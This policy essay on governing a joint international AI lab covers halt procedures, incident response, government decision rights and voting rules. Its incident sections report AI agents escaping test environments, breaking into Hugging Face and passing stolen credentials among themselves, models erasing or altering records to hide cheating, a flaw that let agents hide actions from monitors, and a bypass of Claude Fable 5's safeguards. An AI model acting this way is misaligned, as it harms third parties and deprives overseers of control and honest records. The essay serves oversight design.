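Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure for stopping a training run works as a ladder, with a deadline for each step.

| Time since the alarm | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Any member of the technical staff | Tells the person on duty, who halts the run |
| Within an hour | The staff member who raised the alarm | Sends written reasons to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams |
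| Within several more hours | Those teams, if the threat looks credible | Inform the board and a designated senior government official |
| After that | The board | Extends the pause or lets the run resume, if nobody has settled the matter at a lower level |

The lab would have good reason to halt a run if, for example, the model pursued goals of its own, tried to break out of its training environment or became persuasive enough to manipulate the people supervising it. Senior staff would take turns on duty and have no contact with the model during their shifts, so that it could not talk them out of halting the run.

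Orders to halt can also come from leaders, who may learn of some dangers first, such as a diplomatic crisis over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order a halt through the same person on duty, because the data centres would have no outside connection for shutting them down remotely. In a joint lab, the order might come from the council's chair or a member government.

Other dangerous or complicated workplaces have similar rules. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and many construction firms let workers refuse to continue in hazardous conditions. Airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains, because accidents often happen after someone fails to pass a warning up.

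A lab that relies on one duty officer cannot halt a run if that person is ill, unreachable or disloyal. A joint lab could keep two officers from different member countries on duty and let either one act alone. With three shifts a day, the two posts would take 42 shifts a week to fill, so the lab would need at least nine officers if each worked five shifts a week.

### Sabotage and false alarms

Sabotage is probably a greater risk in a joint lab than in a national one, because it would employ citizens of several countries, and one of their governments might want the lab to fall behind. Honest staff will also make mistakes. The main protection is senior approval for any halt longer than an hour, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

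The first hour of a halt costs €250,000, at the earlier estimate of €6 million a day for a cluster of 100,000 chips. An employee who mistakenly halted the run for an hour every week would waste €13 million a year, about 0.6% of what the cluster costs to run. If a real emergency would do €500 million of damage and a halt would prevent it, halting for an hour is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 2,000.

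The calculation assumes that somebody resolves the alarm within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse's ladder does not specify what happens if nobody senior answers at three in the morning. Restarting the run automatically would make the halt useless when few people are watching, but leaving it stopped indefinitely would help a saboteur. A joint lab could keep the run stopped, require a named deputy to answer within two hours, and send any unresolved halt to the technical board within a day. The charter could also bar staff from halting a run again on evidence that the board has already rejected.

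Failing to stop a run can do much more harm. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face describes an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents in the same type of test broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later got out through a different flaw. But it would have given investigators time to notice that the agents were exchanging messages, which incident-response managers still had not realized in early July.

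OpenAI now expects staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A joint lab should adopt the same rule, because a tired engineer at night will find it easier to follow a standing instruction to pause than to justify stopping an expensive run.

### Contain, preserve, inform, resume

Once a lab suspects that a model has caused harm, it has five things to do, each with its own deadline. The times below are rough estimates for a serious break-in by a model.

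| Act | What starts the clock | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | The harm begins | Minutes to hours |
| Preserve the evidence | Containment begins | Hours, before anyone wipes machines or systems overwrite their logs |
| Inform victims and member governments | The lab suspects its model | A day |
| Inform the public | Victims have had a chance to protect themselves | Days |
| Resume the activity | The lab has made its repairs | Weeks |

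Wiping an infected machine removes the intruder but also destroys the record of what it did, so the lab should disconnect the machine, copy its storage, and only then wipe it. OpenAI did roughly this on 5 July, when it took a compromised server offline and kept its storage. Preserved files also helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

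A joint lab should send its logs to a separate system that its models cannot write to, because a model may tamper with the records. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide that they had cheated on a task.

The lab should tell victims before the public, because an announcement may alert other attackers to an unfixed flaw. It should tell member governments at about the same time as the victims, partly because some victims may be their own agencies. The lab could delay the public announcement until the flaw is fixed, but it should set a latest date in advance, because the investigation will otherwise always seem to need more time.

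### The slowest step in three incidents

The table compares three incidents from 2026, all involving OpenAI's models.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare statistics portal | Escape during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents reach the internet on 8 July and break in on 11–13 July | 18 June in the United States, early 19 June in Australia | 20 September |
| Discovery | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | Apparently the same day |
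| Containment | Begins on 19 July; last copy of the models shut down on 29 July | The agency starts checking the flaw on 14 September | Affected run stopped, then a wider pause |
| Notice | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Email to the Australian agency on 10 September | Public by 25 September |
| Slowest step | Noticing, 11 days | Noticing, up to 54 days, then reporting, 29 days | Repairing before the restart, 11 days |

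In the Hugging Face case, the agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent the break-in. The alert that led to the discovery came 276 hours after the agents got out. That was about 200 hours after the first extraction, so the time to deliberate was about minus 200 hours. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to unnamed people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted before OpenAI noticed.

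The stop was also slow. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime the agents gained deeper control of the company's systems. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Hastings-Woodhouse is probably right that pausing a single training run is technically simple, but stopping a model that many teams use is harder, because the lab has to know where every copy is running. A joint lab should keep a register of copies, or a halt order will not reach all of them.

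The Medicare case was less serious but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past activity, but did not email the agency until 10 September. That was 83 days after the event by Australian dates, or 84 counting from 18 June. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the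 email.

The 54 days before discovery may have been hard to avoid without better monitoring, but OpenAI chose to wait the next 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Because OpenAI waited, the portal's owner didn't know about the flaw for another month, during which anyone else could have found it.

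OpenAI responded much more quickly in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped the run and then suspended training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the escape to the same day, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September. If NDTV were right, OpenAI would have taken 18 days to respond.

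### Telling governments in time

Some governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents, or have agreed deadlines with them. The deadlines differ widely.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
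| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. None of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. If their time limits had run from 12 August, they would have expired on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 27 August in California. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of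 these dates.

All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they could not have shortened the first 54 days. They also give companies a reason not to look hard for incidents. Employees may know about an incident long before the company acknowledges it. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reported on 7 September that the company had submitted an incident report to EU regulators.

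The members of a joint lab would own it as well as regulate it, so they could demand much earlier notice. They could require a short warning within 24 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, followed by fuller reports. The 24 hours should start when any employee has grounds to suspect the model, so that a slow internal investigation does not postpone the deadline.

The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The American CRITIC system for urgent intelligence is an example of how to do this. According to a possibly outdated 1979 description cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, any government official could write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. The agency's automated system delivered the message to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a simulated alert in under ten minutes.

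A joint lab could copy most of this. Any employee could draft a warning, and a duty desk would check it and send it to a named officer in every member country at the same time. The desk would filter out trivial alarms, because governments that receive three false warnings a week will stop waking officials for them. But the desk could suppress a real warning to protect the lab's reputation, so the charter could require it to forward any warning it had not rejected in writing within an hour. Drills would check that the officers' phone numbers still work.

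### How the United States withdrew Claude Fable 5

A government can stop a model within a day if it has a legal tool ready. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon researchers found a way round some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

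Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about a day after Amazon's call.

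The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its legal grounds as a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. S&P Global (2026) reports that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment and not on a phone call.

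The speed came at the expense of precision and legal certainty. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the government chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available on short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. The legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never sees its weights or code, so it is a stretch to call this an export of the technology. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

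The alarm may also have been exaggerated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outside security expert who read Amazon's report told Axios that the response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking countered that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when it first heard of the problem. Both may be right, since a brief pause by Anthropic would have been far less disruptive than a shutdown that lasted almost three weeks.

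A joint lab could act about as quickly, with fewer side effects, by preparing narrower stops beforehand. It could build the means to withdraw a model from one customer, one country or one type of task, and test them before each general release. It could also keep the previous model running as a replacement. During the shutdown, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models. The charter should specify who may order a withdrawal and on what evidence, so that in an emergency the lab would not have to rely on a law written for another purpose.

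### Stops that no person can make in time

Even a well-run halt ladder takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and gives them another 30 to decide whether the alarm is false. A harm that is complete within an hour therefore needs an automatic stop. In July, the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared the first stolen credentials with one another within 26 minutes. Copying a model's weights can be faster still. The thief in the earlier example needed 24 hours, but at 10 gigabytes a second the same copy would take just over three minutes.

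Automatic stops are necessary when an isolated run connects to the outside world, when a large volume of data leaves the machines that store the weights, or when a model interferes with its own monitoring. A run should also stop if it no longer receives a positive signal that its monitor is working, because a model that has disabled its monitor will not trigger any alarms. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

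An unanswered alert should also stop the test. OpenAI is building a system that gives on-call staff a short time to judge an alert and ends the test automatically if they do not respond.

False alarms limit how drastic an automatic stop can be. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000. If each of the ten daily false alarms stopped the entire cluster for an hour, the lab would lose ten hours of computing a day. Freezing only the flagged agent and cutting its network connection would disrupt very little work. The lab can reserve a full shutdown for rare signals, such as several agents leaving their test environments at once. Freezing a single agent may be too little if it has already passed its findings to others, as happened in July. The lab should therefore also be able to freeze every agent that has exchanged messages with it.

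An abrupt stop can also do harm, for example by cutting a model off halfway through repairing a customer's database. For models in public use, the automatic response might be to block new actions and let a person or an older model finish the current one safely. During training and testing there are no customers, so the lab can stop at once.

### Restarting the activity

A restart begins an activity that has stopped, so it should need the same kind of approval as the original start. Once the lab has contained the harm, waiting does not increase the danger, but it leaves chips idle, which creates pressure to resume too soon.

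OpenAI restarted testing very quickly during its July incident. It found on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its servers, rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The repair covered the route the agents had used, but nobody had established that they couldn't find another.

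In September, before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its restricted environments, according to The Tribune. They found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without internet access. The tests gave the company much better grounds for restarting than it had in July, but it still judged its own evidence. An 11-day stop on a cluster of 100,000 chips would waste €66 million.

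Fable 5 came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards. On 26 June, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The early access to Mythos 5 revealed little about Fable 5, the public version, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and different customers. A joint lab would learn more by first giving a small part of the public the model it intended to restore.

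The safety case that Hastings-Woodhouse requires before a restart should explain what went wrong, which similar routes have been tested, and why the monitors would now catch a repeat sooner. People outside the team that ran the activity should do the testing, since that team is usually the most eager to resume.

If every restart required a supermajority vote, engineers would hesitate to stop a run over a small worry, because resuming it could take a week of meetings. The person on duty should therefore be able to resume a run within the first hour if the compliance and risk-monitoring teams agree in writing that the alarm was false. After that hour, or if either team has doubts, the run should stay stopped until the board votes.

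## Which decisions governments must hold themselves

A duty officer can stop a training run within minutes, and a technical board can approve one within weeks. Although the lab's member governments could in principle leave almost every decision to people who act faster than they do, they won't want to, and they would be right to keep some. The response time a decision requires determines which bodies could make it in time. Who should make it also depends on its gravity, meaning how much lasting damage a wrong decision, or a failure to decide, could do to a member country or the public.

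The table sorts twelve decisions by both. A decision counts as urgent if the lab needs it before ministers could meet.

| | Can wait for a council meeting | Needed within days or hours |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | Amend the treaty; publish a model's weights; set the limits of the model spec; move the compute limit for members | Cut off a model acting outside its instructions; withdraw a model that customers rely on; suspend a member government's access; lend an unreleased model to a member under cyberattack |
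| Less grave | Divide computing time; license an invention | Block a trick for getting round safeguards; resume a run after a false alarm |

Most decisions in the table are easy to assign. The council can take the grave ones that can wait, and the technical board and the executive can share the less grave ones. Some entries need to be split first. Dividing computing time among research teams is routine, but dividing it among countries is political. Licensing one invention is a small matter, but Forethought counts handing the project's intellectual property to a private company as a major decision. Decisions that are both grave and urgent are difficult to assign because the governments with the best claim to make them are too slow.

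### Three tests

Governments should keep a decision if the lab cannot undo the resulting act, or if the act shifts power between members or binds people outside the lab. These tests apply to the act itself because judging decisions by their seriousness alone would send too many to the council. For example, failing to cut off a model that is attacking outside computers could be a disaster, but cutting it off does little harm because the lab can switch it on again.

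Publishing weights most clearly fails the first test because it is so hard to undo. Giving one member a copy is almost as hard, and it also makes that member stronger than the others. The compute limit binds outsiders because companies in every member country would have to obey it. A ruling that cuts a country off from trade in AI also binds outsiders. "Binding" has to mean imposing a duty or taking something away, because if it covered every effect on outsiders, the council would have to vote on every software update.

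Cutting off a misbehaving model meets none of these conditions, and neither does suspending an employee who is copying weights. Governments can leave both decisions to the executive despite the stakes.

Approving a large training run is harder to classify. The lab can usually stop a run and delete the result. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that loss of control could in theory happen at any point in a model's development, and nobody can recall a model that has escaped or that a spy has copied. If that risk is more than negligible, approval is irreversible, and governments should either hold the power themselves or expressly give it to a body they trust.

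*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar path for national regulation. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield says the burden would be small because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. A single joint lab would send its member governments even fewer requests.

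### The dispute over delegation

Much of the case for direct control comes from fear of one dominant government. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes more powerful than any state. Whoever controlled the project would then run something close to a world government. In their deliberately simple model, the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting autocratic power. The risk falls from 20% with one leader in charge to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders would all have to collude.

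The calculation assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are independent. A reader commenting on the essay objects that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with opponents at home, so voters in several countries could fall for the same movement. If there were a 5% chance of that happening in all four countries at once, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the original figure. That is still much lower than 20%. But the protection exists only where several governments must actually agree, and if one member can win a vote alone, the risk stays at 20%.

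Legitimacy is a separate reason for governments to hold these decisions themselves, since citizens can vote out a minister who approved a reckless release but not a panel of experts. Petropoulos and colleagues want national political representatives on the lab's main board, partly for the sake of honesty. They argue that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would only push governments to use their influence covertly.

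Governments also have security reasons to stay involved. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels for AI companies. When he wrote in 2024, no company met the third level, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The top level, which should stop the best foreign intelligence services, may require help from a lab's own national agencies, and they are unlikely to help a lab if they cannot influence its decisions on access.

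But ministers are slow, and they have interests of their own. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with influence over research funding might favour projects that help their domestic industries, and they cite political interference in the European Innovation Council as a precedent. Ministers also lack expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how the United States should use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. She wants the experts on an AI project's board to have full votes.

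Governments that delegate decisions to experts still have to decide who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who had saw the risks differently. Whoever appoints the board therefore strongly influences how cautious it will be. American law offers a partial safeguard. The board that oversees nuclear weapons facilities has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may come from one political party. A joint lab could similarly cap the seats per country.

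Deadlock is the other danger of direct control. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which the United States could not collect without some European support. For some of those decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days, and the United States could reach that without any European vote. This kept the satellites on schedule, but it meant that Europe could only delay those decisions, not block them. A joint lab could use a falling threshold for budgets and contracts, but it should not use one for publishing weights, because the dominant member could overcome the others' objections by waiting.

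### Who can pass and who can block under Forethought's plan

Forethought reserves nine decisions for a two-thirds vote:

- which company develops the AI
- what limits to put on the model spec
- when to deploy a model
- when to publish its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a willing applicant
- whether an outside country is in good standing
- how to enforce the project's agreements
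- whether to amend the treaty

All nine meet at least one of the three tests. Every other decision needs only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the equity, could make it alone. Forethought openly accepts this because it makes the project more attractive to Washington and speeds up decisions.

However, the list of nine omits the power to vary the compute limit, so the United States could, at any time and by itself, change what other members may train. It could also approve the start of a training run by itself, subject to a scaling policy that does need a two-thirds vote.

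The outcome of the nine major decisions depends on how members count the votes. The eight other founders share 15% of the equity. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies get no votes. The table treats each percentage point of equity as one vote.

| Who holds votes | Votes in all | Two-thirds | Extra votes the US needs |
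|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Founders, and other countries with 11 | 78 | 52 | None |
| Founders, and other countries with all 23 for sale | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| The same, plus the 10 reserved for countries in good standing | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

While only the founders have votes, the United States would hold 78% of them and could pass any major decision alone. It would keep that power until non-founding countries held more than 11 votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States might never lose that power. On the bottom row, the United States and all eight other founders together would have 67 votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

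If the two-thirds requirement applies to all equity, including shares that carry no votes, the founders would need 66.7 of their 67 votes at the start. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision. New Zealand would therefore have a veto, whereas the United States would have complete control if the requirement covers only voting shares. The draft treaty does not settle which reading is right.

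The summary of the plan adds a second condition that the draft treaty omits, which is that two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree. The United States would therefore need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. The other eight founders form two groups of four. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Either group could block a decision by voting together, so the United States would need the support of at least one founder from each.

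In every version, the United States can block a major decision because it holds more than a third of the votes. The founders' condition is the only part of the voting rule that reliably limits what the United States can pass. Anyone who turned the draft into a treaty without checking the summary would leave out this condition, which is the main protection for the smaller members.

### Three other ways to divide the power

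Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes a coalition to halt AI development, rather than a joint lab, and a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It includes a closely monitored international development project only among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

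The coalition's council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the coalition's technical body. In an emergency, the director-general of the technical body could act alone to change the compute limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

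A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese. Both governments would therefore have to agree before a run could start, which is appropriate for that decision. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, but the veto over that body apparently covers pause orders too, so a government might be able to cancel a pause of its own run. A joint lab that borrowed this structure should exempt pauses from the veto.

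Hastings-Woodhouse gives an expert board binding power over technical safety. The board would mainly approve training at each new compute threshold and particular research uses of a model inside the project, at the checkpoints described earlier. It would have no say over strategy. For example, it could halt development, but the government would decide whether to negotiate with a rival country afterwards. Her closest precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members make binding safety rules, leave most licences for individual plants to lower boards, and settle disputes and appeals.

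She concedes that there is no clear border between safety and strategy. Fear of falling behind a rival could make the board accept more risk without anyone saying so. Using a model to predict a rival's moves also raises questions of both kinds, since the forecasts may be wrong and the rival may react to them. The border would be even harder to draw in a joint lab, because its members would disagree about strategy, while in a national project one president can settle the argument.

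Petropoulos and colleagues reverse this arrangement: their expert boards only advise, and the member states decide. Each country's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic decisions, including changes to operations and admission policy, might need a second supermajority among the founders alone. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the exact threshold to negotiation. They also suggest giving the European Commission a seat as tie-breaker, but this would rarely help with major decisions, because a proposal can fail without a tie, as when it wins 60% of the vote under a two-thirds rule.

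| | Forethought | Scher and colleagues | Hastings-Woodhouse | Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a large run | A simple majority, so the US | Both inspectors, below the ban | Expert board, by supermajority | Member states, on expert advice |
| Who can stop one | A simple majority, or any founder with a kill switch | The technical body, apparently subject to veto | Technical staff at first, then the board; the president | Presumably the executive |
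| What happens in a deadlock | The proposal fails | The proposal fails | The run does not start or resume | The Commission may break a tie |

For a joint lab, a mixture looks better than any of the four. The expert board's refusal of a run should be final, so that politicians in a race cannot overrule a safety objection. For the largest runs, member states should still be able to refuse after the board approves, because they have their own reasons to do so. This second check adds some delay, but a decision to start a run can usually wait.

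### Remedies for decisions that are both grave and urgent

Governments can often decide a principle in advance, leaving only its application to decide in an emergency. For the lab's own governance, Petropoulos and colleagues propose a plan listing capability levels that trigger extra checks, such as wider security clearances or another approval before a major release. Without it, the lab would have to invent those checks under great pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a specialised division to write response plans for stolen weights, threats of military action, a rival's AGI and an attempted power grab inside the project. On a smaller scale, the technical body designed by Scher and colleagues would approve a set of minor changes before a run begins, so that engineers could make them without stopping to ask.

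These rules fail when the parties disagree about whether the trigger has occurred. A rule might require the lab to withdraw any model that gives attackers substantial new help, but in June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about whether Claude Fable 5 did so. The charter should therefore specify the trigger and name the person who decides whether it has occurred.

They also fail if the default is wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that requires the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule would therefore ensure evaluation only if the center had enough staff to finish on time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and the center can finish twenty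 evaluations on time. Ten models would be released without a completed evaluation, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model when the center was busiest.

Provisional acts, such as the director-general's thirty-day changes, let a lower body act first while governments keep the final decision. They work well for tightening a rule, but if a joint lab's council met only in June and December, most thirty-day acts would expire before its next meeting. The charter would have to require a special session or let members vote remotely.

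The rule for what happens after thirty days also determines who holds the veto. Suppose the director-general in Scher and colleagues' agreement lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP because a new algorithm makes small runs dangerous. If either the United States or China withholds its approval, the old limit returns, and a developer planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP only has to wait until day 31. If the new limit instead stayed until both countries voted to lift it, either country could keep the stricter limit in place. But an official could then make near-permanent law for both countries, and neither would be likely to sign. The draft also doesn't specify whether the director-general could impose the same change again on day 31. Without a limit on renewals, the director-general could keep a provisional change in force indefinitely.

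Making an act provisional offers no protection when its effects are permanent. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals in a member country, and the lab has an unreleased model that could find and repair the flaws they are using. The director-general lends that country's government a copy of the weights for thirty days. If the council then refuses to confirm the loan, the permission lapses, but the government still has the weights. A better emergency power would let the government use the model on the lab's machines, where the lab could end access at any time. Even then, the users could keep whatever the model had found, including flaws that would help them attack somebody else. The charter should limit provisional powers to acts the lab can reverse. When an emergency seems to call for an irreversible act, the lab should look for a weaker substitute.

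Governments could decide faster if each member kept a permanent delegate on call with authority to vote in an emergency. Forethought's founders' condition requires the agreement of the United States and five of the eight other members. If each of the eight governments has a 70% chance of answering within a day, the chance that at least five answer in time is 81%, even if all eight would agree. With delegates who are available 95% of the time, that chance rises above 99.9%.

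This works only if delegates may approve decisions without first consulting their governments. A foreign ministry that lets an official commit the country on the budget may not let the same official lend out a dangerous model. Governments could give delegates written limits, renewed each year, on what they may approve alone. The delegates would also need enough technical knowledge to question the lab's staff, and they would be obvious targets for spies. They would still be too slow for an emergency that is over in an hour.

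Kill switches give individual governments the most control, because a government can use one without anyone else's agreement. Forethought's plan gives kill switches to all nine founders to guard against an American takeover. The project would also, if technically feasible, encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Neither safeguard appears in the draft treaty.

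If each of the nine governments has a 2% chance in any year of using its shutdown switch wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is 17%, or about one needless shutdown every six years. Requiring two governments to act together would cut that to 1.3% a year. But in the takeover that the switches are meant to prevent, the second government whose agreement is needed might be an ally of the offender, or might hesitate too long. A government could also try to win a budget dispute by threatening to use its switch.

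A switch in a distant capital also cannot work if the data centre has no outside connection, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Forethought's switches would need either such a connection, which attackers could try to use, or an officer from each founding country inside every building. A host government planning a takeover could send those officers home first.

Switches also cannot recall a copy of the weights that has already left the data centre. Dividing the encrypted weights helps protect a model in storage, but the chips need usable weights to run it. A government that seized a working data centre might therefore get the complete weights unless the switch took effect before the seizure was complete.

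No single remedy covers all four of the grave and urgent decisions in the first table, but a combination can cover most of them.

| Decision | Who acts first | Who confirms | If nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a model acting outside its instructions | Duty officer, within minutes | Technical board, within a day | The model stays off |
| Withdraw a model that customers rely on | Executive, within hours, only for the dangerous uses | Delegates, within three days | It stays withdrawn for those uses until the council meets |
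| Suspend a member government's access | Executive, within hours | Council, without the accused member, within thirty days | Access returns |
| Lend an unreleased model to a member under attack | Delegates, within a day, for use on the lab's machines only | Council, within thirty days | The loan ends |

The arrangement for suspending a member would probably fail against the dominant member. In Forethought's project, for example, members with 15% of the equity would be judging the United States, which would hold 52% and host half the chips. The United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed this, or to obey the verdict. The other founders' best leverage would lie outside the lab. Forethought thinks that before joining they could threaten, among other things, to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines. They could repeat the threat later, but a country with a full data centre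 could run it for months or years before feeling the shortage.

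## How many decision cycles short timelines allow

A joint lab's members need time to apply their rules, see how well they work and correct them. How much time they have depends on two dates. One is the founding of the lab, and the other is the milestone after which mistakes become much harder to correct, such as AI that can do the work of AI researchers. For any class of decision, the number of decision cycles before the milestone is

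decision cycles = (months to the milestone − months to found the lab) ÷ months in one cycle

Round the result down, because an unfinished cycle gives the lab nothing to learn from, and treat a negative result as zero.

Suppose talks open in January 2027 and take twelve months, and the lab opens in January 2028. If a milestone arrives in mid-2028, the lab will have operated for six months. In that time, a council that meets every six months holds 6 ÷ 6 = 1 session, and a yearly budget completes 6 ÷ 12 cycles, which rounds down to 0. The table counts six weeks as 1.5 months.

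| Decision | Months in one cycle | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | October 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council session | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Budget | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
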